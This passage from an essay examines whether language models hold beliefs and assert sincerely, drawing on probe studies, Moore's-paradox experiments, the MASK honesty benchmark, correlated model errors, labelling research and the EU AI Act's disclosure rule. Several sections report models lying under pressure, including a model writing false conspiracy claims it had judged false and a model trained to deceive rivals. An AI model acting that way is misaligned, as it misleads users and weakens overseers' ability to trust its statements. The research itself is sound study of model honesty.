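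Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, that could stand for the model's degree of belief about a case. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = *α* + *β* × log-odds of *z*

where *α* and *β* stay the same for a given prompt across all cases. Together they fix how high *z* must be before the model tends to say yes, and *β* also fixes how sharply it switches. The formula is rigid on purpose, because a flexible enough formula could squeeze any behaviour at all into one number.

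Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula in two areas and tested it in the third.

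This is good evidence that strong models' answers are consistent with their decisions, as a believer's would be. But the questions had only two possible answers, and the prompts gave the models no reason to deceive anyone, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a model has such a reason.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers look for beliefs that a model isn't expressing by using a probe, a small separate program that takes some of the numbers representing a statement inside the model and guesses whether the statement is true. They train the probe on statements they have already labelled true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to using a brain scan to work out whether someone believes a claim.

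Probes do well on the kind of statement they were trained on. The usual score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports scores above 0.95 for probes on the model Llama-3.3-70B when the training and test statements came from the same set. The probes did not always transfer to other sets. One trained on a kind of lying in which the situation reverses what the listener expects scored only about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A probe trained on every set at once did well on all of them. The model may therefore have a uniform marker of truth, but a probe trained on one kind of example can easily find something else.

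*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how that can happen. In a simple game, the prompt tells a model that a switch is set to 1 or 0, and the model must report the setting truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, the true setting always matches the answer the model is supposed to give. The probe might have learned to read either the setting or the expected answer, and the researcher couldn't tell which from the training data.

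With rivals, the true setting and the required answer are opposites, so the probe's scores for detecting them add up to 1. Jayabahu tested a Gemma model that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time. The ally-trained probe scored 0.006 at detecting the truth, so it detected the required answer almost perfectly. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 at detecting the truth from the same internal activity, but a researcher who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

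The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the mixture of conversations may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also stated the setting, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of it. Jayabahu therefore claims only that the truth can be decoded from the model's activity, not that the model believes or uses it.

To show that a model uses an internal state, researchers need to change that state and observe what the model writes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) cites earlier work by Li and colleagues, who made models' answers more truthful by pushing the models' internal activity in the direction that probes associate with truth.

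Sturgeon and colleagues studied what happens when a model plays someone with outdated beliefs. For example, a model playing Charles Darwin will say that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They used 15 characters and scaled the probe's readings so that 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. After they trained Llama-3.3-70B on 300 answers in a character's voice, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the probe's reading for falsehoods the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. When challenged on one of these falsehoods, the model stood by it 14% of the time.

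Other training had a deeper effect. One method has a model absorb a written description of a character and then train on its own reflections in that character. This raised the reading by 0.12, and the model then defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. There, the reading for falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators rose by 0.28.

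The lightly trained Darwin is the best candidate here for a model whose statements differ from its beliefs. It produces claims Darwin would have made, abandons them under mild pressure, and still represents most of them internally in a way similar to other falsehoods. But Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. A claim about the aether is both false and rare in modern writing, so a probe for truth and a probe for likelihood would both give it a low reading.

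### Moore's sentence as a test

A model could have beliefs without understanding that assertions are supposed to express them. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models for this understanding using Moore's paradox, the absurdity of asserting something while denying that one believes it. Eleven were open-weight models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They ran each model with and without written reasoning before its answer.

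The experiment used 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and three sentences built from each. The first had the form of Moore's paradox: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The second was sensible and ended "but that's okay", and the third was a contradiction and ended "but it isn't". The models were told that someone called Robin had sincerely said one of these sentences, and were asked whether it made sense. Overall, they accepted the sensible sentence most often, Moore's sentence less often and the contradiction least often, which is also how people rank them.

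The models might have memorised that sentences of this form are bad. Zheng and colleagues therefore reworded the denial of belief, or put other material between the two halves. None of the model families accepted the altered versions more often than the original. The researchers then kept the words and changed what Robin was doing. In the new story, a teacher asks pupils to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads from the worksheet that the side gate is closed and adds, "but I don't believe that."

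Moore's sentence makes sense in the classroom because Robin is reading the first half aloud from the worksheet, not asserting it. The models' acceptance of the sentence rose there by 53 percentage points with reasoning and by 40 without. The classroom alone does not explain the increase, because acceptance of the sensible sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. Acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half isn't on the worksheet, fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. So most of the models distinguished asserting from reading aloud, and did so more clearly when they reasoned first.

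#### A speaker and a listener

Zheng and colleagues wanted to know whether the models reached these judgements as Grice's hearer would, by working out what state of mind a speaker must be in. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical theory of conversation with three parts. In its formulas, *u* is what Robin says, *s* is a situation she might be in, *P*(*s*) is how likely that situation was beforehand, and ⟦*u*⟧(*s*) is 1 if *u* is literally true in *s* and 0 if it isn't. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

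- A literal listener considers only whether the words are true: *L*₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × ⟦*u*⟧(*s*)
- A speaker prefers words that would lead this listener to her actual situation: *S*₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ *L*₀(*s* | *u*)
- A full listener asks in which situations such a speaker would have said those words: *L*₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × *S*₁(*u* | *s*)

These formulas get Moore's paradox wrong because they let Robin say anything true. If the gate is closed and she has no idea whether it is, Moore's sentence is true, but she still can't sensibly assert it. Zheng and colleagues therefore add a term *A*(*s*, *u*), which is 1 if the rules for what Robin is doing allow her to say *u* and 0 if they don't. When all the situations are equally likely beforehand, the speaker becomes

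*S*₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ *A*(*s*, *u*) / *n*(*u*)

where *n*(*u*) is the number of situations in which *u* is literally true. Dividing by it favours more informative sentences, since a sentence that is true in fewer situations tells the listener more.

Two rules for assertion echo Grice's submaxims of quality. One allows a speaker to assert only what her evidence supports, and the other only what she believes. Neither rule applies when she is reading aloud.

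| Robin's situation | Is Moore's sentence literally true? | May she say it under the evidence rule? | May she say it under the belief rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate is closed, and she has checked and believes it | No | No | No |
| The gate is closed, but she has no evidence and no opinion | Yes | No | No |
| The gate is closed and looked closed to her, but a feeling makes her believe it is open | Yes | Yes | No |
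| The gate is open and she knows it, but she is reading "The side gate is closed" aloud | No | Yes | Yes |

In the last situation, for instance, Robin may say either the plain sentence or Moore's. The plain sentence is true in three of the four situations and Moore's in two, so their weights are 1/3 and 1/2. The formula gives her a 40% chance of saying the plain sentence and a 60% chance of adding that she doesn't believe it.

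For the experiment, Zheng and colleagues extended the list to 12 situations, drawn from the models' suggestions about why Robin might say such things. They asked each model, as speaker, how likely Robin was to say each sentence in each situation. Separately, they asked it, as listener, how likely each situation was given what she had said.

As speakers, the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models came closest to the belief rule. The K2 models, when they reasoned, fitted both rules equally well. The two rules differ when Robin has evidence that the gate is closed but believes it is open. Almost all the models' answers allowed her to say that it is open. Stella, the creationist who teaches evolution because the evidence favours it, is in the same position. By the standard most of these models applied to Robin, Stella could tell her pupils that evolution is false, but not that it is true.

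If a model interpreted Moore's sentence by reasoning from its own choices as a speaker, it would trace the sentence only to situations in which it would use it. Most models didn't do this. Zheng and colleagues took the situations in which a model would never use the sentence as a speaker, and counted how many of them it still treated as possible as a listener. The share was between 2% and 34% without reasoning, depending on the model family, and between 27% and 58% with reasoning. In most of these mismatches, Robin wrongly believed that the gate was open.

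The 1,741 traces of written reasoning suggest how the models judged the sentence. In 70% of the traces where it came without context, the model recalled that Moore's sentence is paradoxical, or that assertion implies belief, and rejected it. The Qwen and Claude models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their traces. No trace contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but here it agrees with the ratings.

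They conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". That seems right for these models, though most were fairly small and larger ones may differ. The speaker and listener ratings also have no human comparison, so it is unclear how consistent people would be.

Every question was about Robin's beliefs, so the experiment did not test whether the models have beliefs of their own. Someone who has memorised the rule from a philosophy textbook still has beliefs, and Williams and Bayne's toddler may have beliefs about the zoo long before she can explain what is wrong with Moore's sentence. A program could apply the rule perfectly to Robin and believe nothing. The experiment does weaken an argument from fluency. A model's ability to explain that assertion requires belief is poor evidence that its own assertions meet that requirement.

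### Telling a lie from a mistake

A more direct test is to ask a model a question without pressure, then give it a reason to answer differently. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,500 examples. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives without pressure, as long as that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions.

Scale Labs' *MASK*, the public ranking based on the test, describes the procedure. For a true-or-false claim, the testers ask the model three times the same neutral question, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the answers agree, they ask two related questions. If those answers are consistent with the earlier ones, the model counts as having a belief. In a separate conversation, a prompt then pushes the model towards the opposite claim, such as a request to continue a misleading draft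 or protect an employer's reputation. Another model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims.

MASK compares a model's statement with its answer to a neutral question to distinguish lies from mistakes. Suppose a model writes that the last ferry leaves at nine, when it leaves at eight. If the model also says nine when asked neutrally, it is mistaken, but if it says eight, the test counts the original sentence as a lie. The bullshit index also compares a model's claims with its separate answers, but it measures correlation across many statements, whereas MASK can identify a particular statement that contradicts the model's own answer.

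In early 2025, lying was common among the 30 models that Ren and colleagues tested. Of the models they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 27% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63%. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (correlation −0.60).

Later scores range from about 42 to 96 in Scale Labs' ranking, where 100 means that a model never lied. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scores 95 and Mistral Medium 3 scores 43. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, gives that model 95.4%, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's results, reports that most of seven newer models fit the old pattern of greater accuracy without greater honesty, but two were much more honest than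 their computing power would predict.

Progress has not been steady even at one company. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, the model scored lower than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a developer's instructions called for it. Its written reasoning identified the claim as false, then described the request as "low-harm", and the model complied.

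This is close to what a person does when telling a white lie, and it is hard to describe without mentioning something like belief. But it may not always be lying. If the reader understands that the model is playing a conspiracy theorist, Anthropic's guidelines would call the statement performative. Ren and colleagues left out obvious role-play for this reason, but they built the intention to mislead into their prompts and did not check whether the model had it.

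The scoring also doesn't penalize a model for evading the question or for having no stable belief, and Scale Labs puts such replies at between 25% and 35% of the total. A model that answered every neutral question at random would mostly count as having no belief, and so would get a high honesty score. Grice's first submaxim, read literally, has the same problem, because a source without beliefs can never break it. A high score is evidence of sincerity only if there is also evidence that the model had beliefs to contradict.

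In 27% of Scale Labs' examples, the testers put the facts in the prompt and assume the model believes them, without asking about its beliefs. Jayabahu's warning about stored copies applies here too, although a model that reads a timetable and then writes the wrong time has done something wrong on any account.

### Claims that outrun their evidence

Probes and MASK do not test whether a model has good grounds for what it says. The second submaxim requires such grounds, so a model could break it even by honestly stating a claim it believes. In Anthropic's tests of factual knowledge without web access, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Presumably it lacked good grounds for some of the extra answers.

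A speaker can also break the second submaxim by wording a claim too strongly. "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair memory" needs much less support than "Without question, sleep deprivation destroys memory." Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, looked for such overstatement in 225 argumentative texts. Experts wrote 75 of them and other people wrote 75, all before ChatGPT's release. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the other 75 on matching topics.

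Bakhshi counts rhetorical devices, such as lists of three and rhetorical questions, and two kinds of caution. Genuine markers limit a claim or point to its source, as "may" and "some studies suggest" do. Performed hesitancy sounds thoughtful but limits nothing, for example when a writer calls an issue complex and moves on. The main measure combines them:

*δ* = (*ρ* × *ε*ₚ) / (*ε*₉ + 1)

Here *ρ* is the number of rhetorical devices per sentence, *ε*ₚ the number of performed markers per sentence, and *ε*₉ the number of genuine markers per sentence. A 100-sentence essay with 20 devices, 10 performed markers and 25 genuine markers would score (0.2 × 0.1) / 1.25, or 0.016. With five performed markers, it would score 0.008.

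The models' essays averaged 0.017, compared with 0.009 for experts and 0.012 for non-experts. Much of the difference came from performed hesitancy, which was twice as common in the models' essays as in those of either human group. The models used genuine markers less often than experts but more often than non-experts.

This is evidence about style. It doesn't show that the models lacked evidence for what they wrote, because Bakhshi never compares a claim with the research behind it. The formula also multiplies rhetoric by performed hesitancy, so an essay full of wild claims would score zero if it contained no performed hesitancy. The sentence "The last ferry leaves at nine" would also score zero, whether the writer had read the timetable or made up the time. A language model did the counting, and nobody systematically checked its judgements against those of human readers. The prompts also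 included an instruction to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have changed how often the models hedged.

### From a model's beliefs to a sincere page

A model that passes all these tests has a state that tracks the truth about ferries and guides its answers, and it rarely contradicts that state under pressure. It could still write an insincere page, because the tests show how the model tends to behave, and sincerity is a property of particular sentences.

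To show that "The last ferry leaves at nine" was sincere, someone would need evidence about the model when it wrote the sentence. The model must have had a belief-like state about this ferry, not just about ferries in general. That state must have been part of the reason it wrote "nine", since a model that would have written "nine" without that state was only guessing or performing. The model must also have been presenting the sentence as true, which depends on whether the owner had asked for a guide or an advertisement.

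Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case for a while, then split the conversation into separate copies and compared the copies' beliefs. They found that a model's beliefs change appreciably as it reasons, so it can believe something during one conversation that it would not believe at the start of a new one. Asking the model about the ferry a week later might therefore reveal a different belief from the one it held when it wrote the page.

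A publisher could easily collect some of this evidence. Before the run ends, a program could ask the model neutral questions about each claim, as the MASK testers do, and hold back any sentence that contradicts the answers. This would catch some insincere sentences, but not an honest mistake about the timetable. The publisher could also keep the request and the sources with the page. A reader who has only the finished page can't collect this evidence.

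## What readers lose when they cannot presume belief

A visitor who finds "The last ferry leaves at nine" on a web page can only presume that someone believes the sentence, or decline to. If she presumes it, she normally infers four things besides the departure time:

1. Someone judged the sentence true, and could have judged it false.
2. Someone thought it worth telling her.
3. There is someone she can ask about it.
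4. If a second person tells her the same thing, that is a second judgement.

Belief, willingness to answer questions, independent judgement and the decision that a sentence is worth saying do not always occur together. An islander who repeats what a neighbour told him may believe it and be happy to answer questions, but he has not judged independently whether it is true. A liar has decided that the sentence is worth saying without judging it true.

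Grice's maxim of quality concerns only whether speakers judge a claim to be true. A LessWrong moderator thinks it matters more whether they judge it worth saying. In the forum's debate about marking generated text, other moderators had worried about first-person remarks that are false if a model made them up. This moderator cared more that people who post a statement implicitly vouch that it is interesting and worth including in a wider conversation, whether or not it is their own opinion. A commenter agreed, and added that writing something yourself proves that you put work into it, but that models make this proof much easier to fake. Schwitzgebel similarly argues that an expert's authorship is evidence of a text's worth.

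Readers often give a text this credit before checking whether it deserves it. The moderator had seen readers vote obviously generated posts up to about 20 points. One user offered a model's comment as an example of decent machine writing, then changed their mind after others criticised it.

The moderator's ranking suits a discussion forum better than a ferry guide. Forum readers can assess an argument, but they need help deciding which arguments deserve their time. The visitor already knows she wants the departure time, and needs it to be right. But she still relies on someone's judgment about what to include when she draws conclusions from what the guide leaves out. If it doesn't mention fog, she will assume fog seldom stops the ferry, because an islander who had been stranded would have warned her. If a model wrote the guide, it may have left fog out only because most ferry guides do.

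Few readers ever write to an author, but they still benefit from being able to, because an author who expects questions has a reason to check the timetable before writing.

### Ten pages that give the same time

A visitor who doubts that there is a nine o'clock ferry might look for other pages that confirm it. How much those pages should reassure her depends on how many separate judgements they are based on. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

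She first thinks nine o'clock is a tenth as likely as eight, so the odds for nine are 1 to 10. Each islander she asks is three times as likely to answer "nine" if that is right as if it is wrong, so each "nine" triples the odds. If ten islanders have found out independently and all answer "nine", their answers multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to about 5,900 to 1.

If the visitor relies on ten pages that repeat one model's output instead of on the islanders, and the model is exactly as reliable as one islander, she has only one answer, copied ten times. The odds that it is nine o'clock triple only once, to 3 to 10, or a 23% chance. If she treats the pages as ten independent sources, she will be almost certain of a time that is probably wrong.

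Belief alone doesn't supply the missing judgements, because a person's approval corroborates a claim only to the extent that they would have rejected it if it were false. Suppose ten editors each skim the model's sentence, come to believe it and publish it. If each editor would approve 95% of correct times and 80% of wrong ones, each approval multiplies the odds that the time is correct by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. If the odds start at 3 to 10 and the editors' lapses are independent, the ten approvals raise them to about 1.7 to 1. A single editor who checked the timetable, and would approve 95% of correct times but only 5% of wrong ones, would multiply the same starting odds by 19, raising them to 5.7 to 1.

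### How often models make the same mistakes

Ten real pages will usually fall somewhere between these extremes, since their owners may have used different models. That helps only if different models make different mistakes.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so independent people would also agree more often than chance. But Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they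 came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes without giving readers more independent opinions.

Asking a different model is still better than asking the same one again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports how strongly small models' errors correlated when they estimated quantities. On three of four question sets, a model's errors correlated at about 0.9 with its own on a second attempt, and at about 0.6 with another model's. On the fourth set, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.37.

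Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned such correlations into a number of independent opinions. Nine models from seven companies judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the effective number of votes is

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

On the main set of 1,000 items, *φ* was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent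 votes.

People aren't fully independent either. Kohli estimated that panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The table below applies these figures to the ferry by tripling the odds for each independent vote. This is only a rough guide, because judging sentences is different from reporting departure times.

| Ten sources that all give nine o'clock | Effective votes | Odds that nine is right | Chance that nine is right |
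|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model's output | 1 | 3 to 10 | 23% |
| Ten different models | 2.2 to 2.5 | 1.1 to 1.6 to 1 | 53% to 62% |
| Ten people, as independent as the annotators | 4.0 to 5.8 | 8 to 58 to 1 | 89% to 98% |
| Ten fully independent witnesses | 10 | 5,900 to 1 | 99.98% |

The correlation between two particular models varies a great deal from task to task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks, though several other models' errors correlated at about 0.9. In Kohli's main test, Claude and Gemini were the most closely correlated pair, at 0.60. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put their correlation at 0.74 on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. A reader therefore can't tell from the brand names alone whether two models are giving her independent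 opinions.

The average across Spiro's three models was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have identical errors even if they worked independently.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at how often two models both accept the same false claim. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

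*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both would accept 0.5% of them if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read models' verdicts from their internal activity, and found average correlations of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. At those correlations, both models would accept 2.9% of false claims if they came from the same family and 2.2% if they came from different families, so choosing a model from another family removes only a small part of the overlap. In the researchers' tests, that choice made no consistent difference because some pairs were so much more accurate than others.

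They also found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The test was harsh because every true claim had a false counterpart, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" for "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Most web pages presumably contain a smaller share of falsehoods.

Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen problems is a small number, but the result suggests that there are some questions every model gets wrong.

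Agreement between models can also reassure readers while hiding a difference between models and people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed what pupils had misunderstood in 100 items from mathematics tutoring. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the human consensus was only 0.52 to 0.60.

### Six feared effects on the web

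If so many pages lack independent judgements, the web as a whole might be getting less accurate or more uniform. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked for these effects in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed to sample 10,000 addresses, at most one per site, from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. They took the earliest stored copy of each address and ran the longest paragraph of each English page through the Pangram detector, excluding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words.

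By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew Research Center later found the same share among dated pages. Dolezal and colleagues also asked a representative sample of American adults about six feared effects of AI text, with about 300 people answering about each effect. They then tested whether each effect was stronger in months with more AI text.

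| Feared effect | Adults who agreed | What the researchers measured | Correlation with AI text | Found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas and viewpoints | 60.9% | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes (*p* = 0.004) |
| More factual errors | 75.1% | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | No (*p* = 0.27) |
| Artificially cheerful writing | 72.0% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | Yes (*p* = 0.0003) |
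| Fewer links to outside sources | 69.9% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No (*p* = 0.48) |
| Longer text with less content | 60.7% | How far a computer could compress the text | −0.02 | No (*p* = 0.89) |
| One uniform style | 83.0% | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | No (*p* = 0.17) |

As far as this study shows, the public was therefore right about two effects, but the two that most people believed in did not appear. The survey figures for factual errors call for some caution because the reported shares who agreed, disagreed and were neutral add up to 110%.

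The result on accuracy is weaker than it looks. A model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online searched for evidence about them. Each person handled claims from five articles, so together they covered at most 250 articles, or about eight a month. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate rise in errors. The study also compared months rather than individual pages, so it doesn't show that generated pages are as accurate as human ones.

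The error rate also left out claims for which the fact-checkers found too little evidence either way. A writer who makes up a detail that can't be checked therefore breaks Grice's second submaxim without raising the error rate. The study is evidence against a flood of plain falsehoods, but it didn't measure whether more claims now lack support.

The loss of variety is more directly relevant to corroboration. Pages the detector flagged were 33% more similar in meaning to one another than other pages were. Some of the similarity could be because they cover the same popular topics, and two pages about the same ferry should resemble each other. But if generated pages also tend to repeat the same opinions, readers who compare several pages will get fewer separate judgements than they think, even if each page is as accurate as before.

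### What a label does to trust

Readers trust a text less when they learn that a model wrote it. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC web page. For a random half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report. That group rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. They were also less interested in learning about the policy, but no less likely to support it and no more worried about misinformation in general.

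Both groups read the same words, so the article's accuracy can't explain the difference. The label had a weaker effect on people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, though Wang and colleagues had expected a stronger one. They ran the experiment in mid-2024, when about half of the people asked had heard little or nothing about the technology, so the effect may be different now.

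Other experiments varied whether the text was true. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes one in which labeling headlines "AI-generated" made them seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them. This happened whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or a model had written them. The researchers thought readers took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work. That may be a reasonable reading, but lowering trust in true and false headlines equally doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

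A label can also make unlabelled material seem more credible than it is. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports a study of claims illustrated with images, some of them generated. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with generated images, as intended. But they also made people more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled images.

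*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either people or AI. Attributing the profiles to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI writing. Web readers are in that position, since they know some pages are generated but usually can't tell which.

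Readers can also lose trust in people who admit using AI. *"Is This Book AI-Generated?"* (2026) reports that, across 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it. Honest publishers may therefore be at a disadvantage, because those who use AI without saying so avoid this loss of trust unless someone finds out.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* mentions a study in which people trusted labelled news articles less while still rating them accurate and fair. Their lower trust was not necessarily irrational, because they may have wanted something besides accuracy, such as an author who thought the story worth telling or could answer questions about it. The study doesn't establish that this was their reason, but it does show that people mean more by trust than accuracy.

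### When the human source is worse

Presuming belief can mislead readers as well, because human sources are sometimes insincere and sometimes sincerely out of date.

Readers who don't know the source often prefer machine-written text. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, cite a study in which sixteen American law professors rated short answers without knowing who had written them, and preferred the models' answers to their peers'. *"Is This Book AI-Generated?"* reports that even before language models, readers who didn't know the source sometimes rated computer-written news as more credible than human-written news.

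Experts judge accuracy better than most people, but even they can prefer an answer that is wrong. Manrique and colleagues put 1,042 questions about Colombian law to 15 models without internet access. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were the right ones. Models whose answers seemed more relevant to the question tended to be less correct (rank correlation −0.46), so an answer can seem helpful for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right. The study doesn't show how well a Colombian lawyer would do from memory, and a model that could look up the law would probably do better.

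Spiro's forecasting study found that an online community's combined forecast was more accurate than any of the three models tested. The community's error score was 0.084, and the best model's was 0.161. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so newer models may have closed the gap. The study also compared single models with a crowd of at least 20 people per question, whose individual errors partly cancelled out. A typical member of that crowd may have been no more accurate than the models.

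Human judgements also show biases found in models. Spiro compared how far models and people overestimated the chances of events in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns were similar (correlation 0.87), which suggests that the models learned some of their biases from people, but with only five areas the similarity could be a coincidence.

High accuracy can make up for a lack of independent judgements. Suppose the visitor knows that a particular model is right about ferries 99 times out of 100, and that the only possible answers are eight and nine. If it answers "nine", the odds in favour of nine rise by a factor of 99, from 1:10 to about 10:1. Four independent islanders who each triple the odds would raise them by a factor of only 81, so the model is better evidence than all four together. Nine more pages generated from the same answer would leave the odds at 10:1,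 but one islander who had found out independently would raise them to about 30:1.

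## Whether labels and named editors can replace the missing speaker

A visitor to an island's website usually can't tell whether a model wrote the ferry guide or whether anybody checked it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required some publishers either to tell readers that a model wrote a text or to have checked it.

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to organisations and professionals who use an AI system to generate or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that the text is artificially generated or altered, unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Another exception covers uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.

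### Which texts the EU rule covers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how national authorities should apply the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission considers a text published if a fairly large and indefinite number of people can read it, even behind a paywall. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and any economic or cultural development that people may want to debate. The rule covers a newspaper's AI-generated summary of its report on a town council's decision and a weather institute's AI-generated storm warning. It does not cover an AI-generated fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot gives only to the person who asked for it.

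Advertising is mostly outside the rule too, unless it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The owner who has Claude write an article persuading visitors to come by ferry therefore probably needn't label it, although such an article is especially unlikely to have a believing speaker. If Claude wrote about the council's decision to cancel the nine o'clock ferry, she would need either a label or a reviewer. A plain list of departure times is harder to classify, because public services are on the Commission's list but the subject must also merit public debate or scrutiny.

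The duty falls on whoever decides to use the AI system and for what purpose, not on a platform that merely hosts the result. Publishers outside the EU also have to comply if they foresee that people in the EU will use the text. That would include many websites with anonymous owners, though an authority would have to find the owners to enforce the duty.

### What counts as review

For the European Commission, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of a text and at least checks its facts. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, actually controls the content and can change or reject it on substantive grounds. Correcting grammar, having an editorial policy, running an automated check or giving a quick approval isn't enough. If a model makes substantive changes after the editor has approved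 the text, the exemption lapses.

An editor therefore qualifies for the exemption by comparing the model's article with the council's minutes, but not by skimming the article. A website that uses a second model to check the first doesn't qualify either, even if the second model catches more errors than most editors would.

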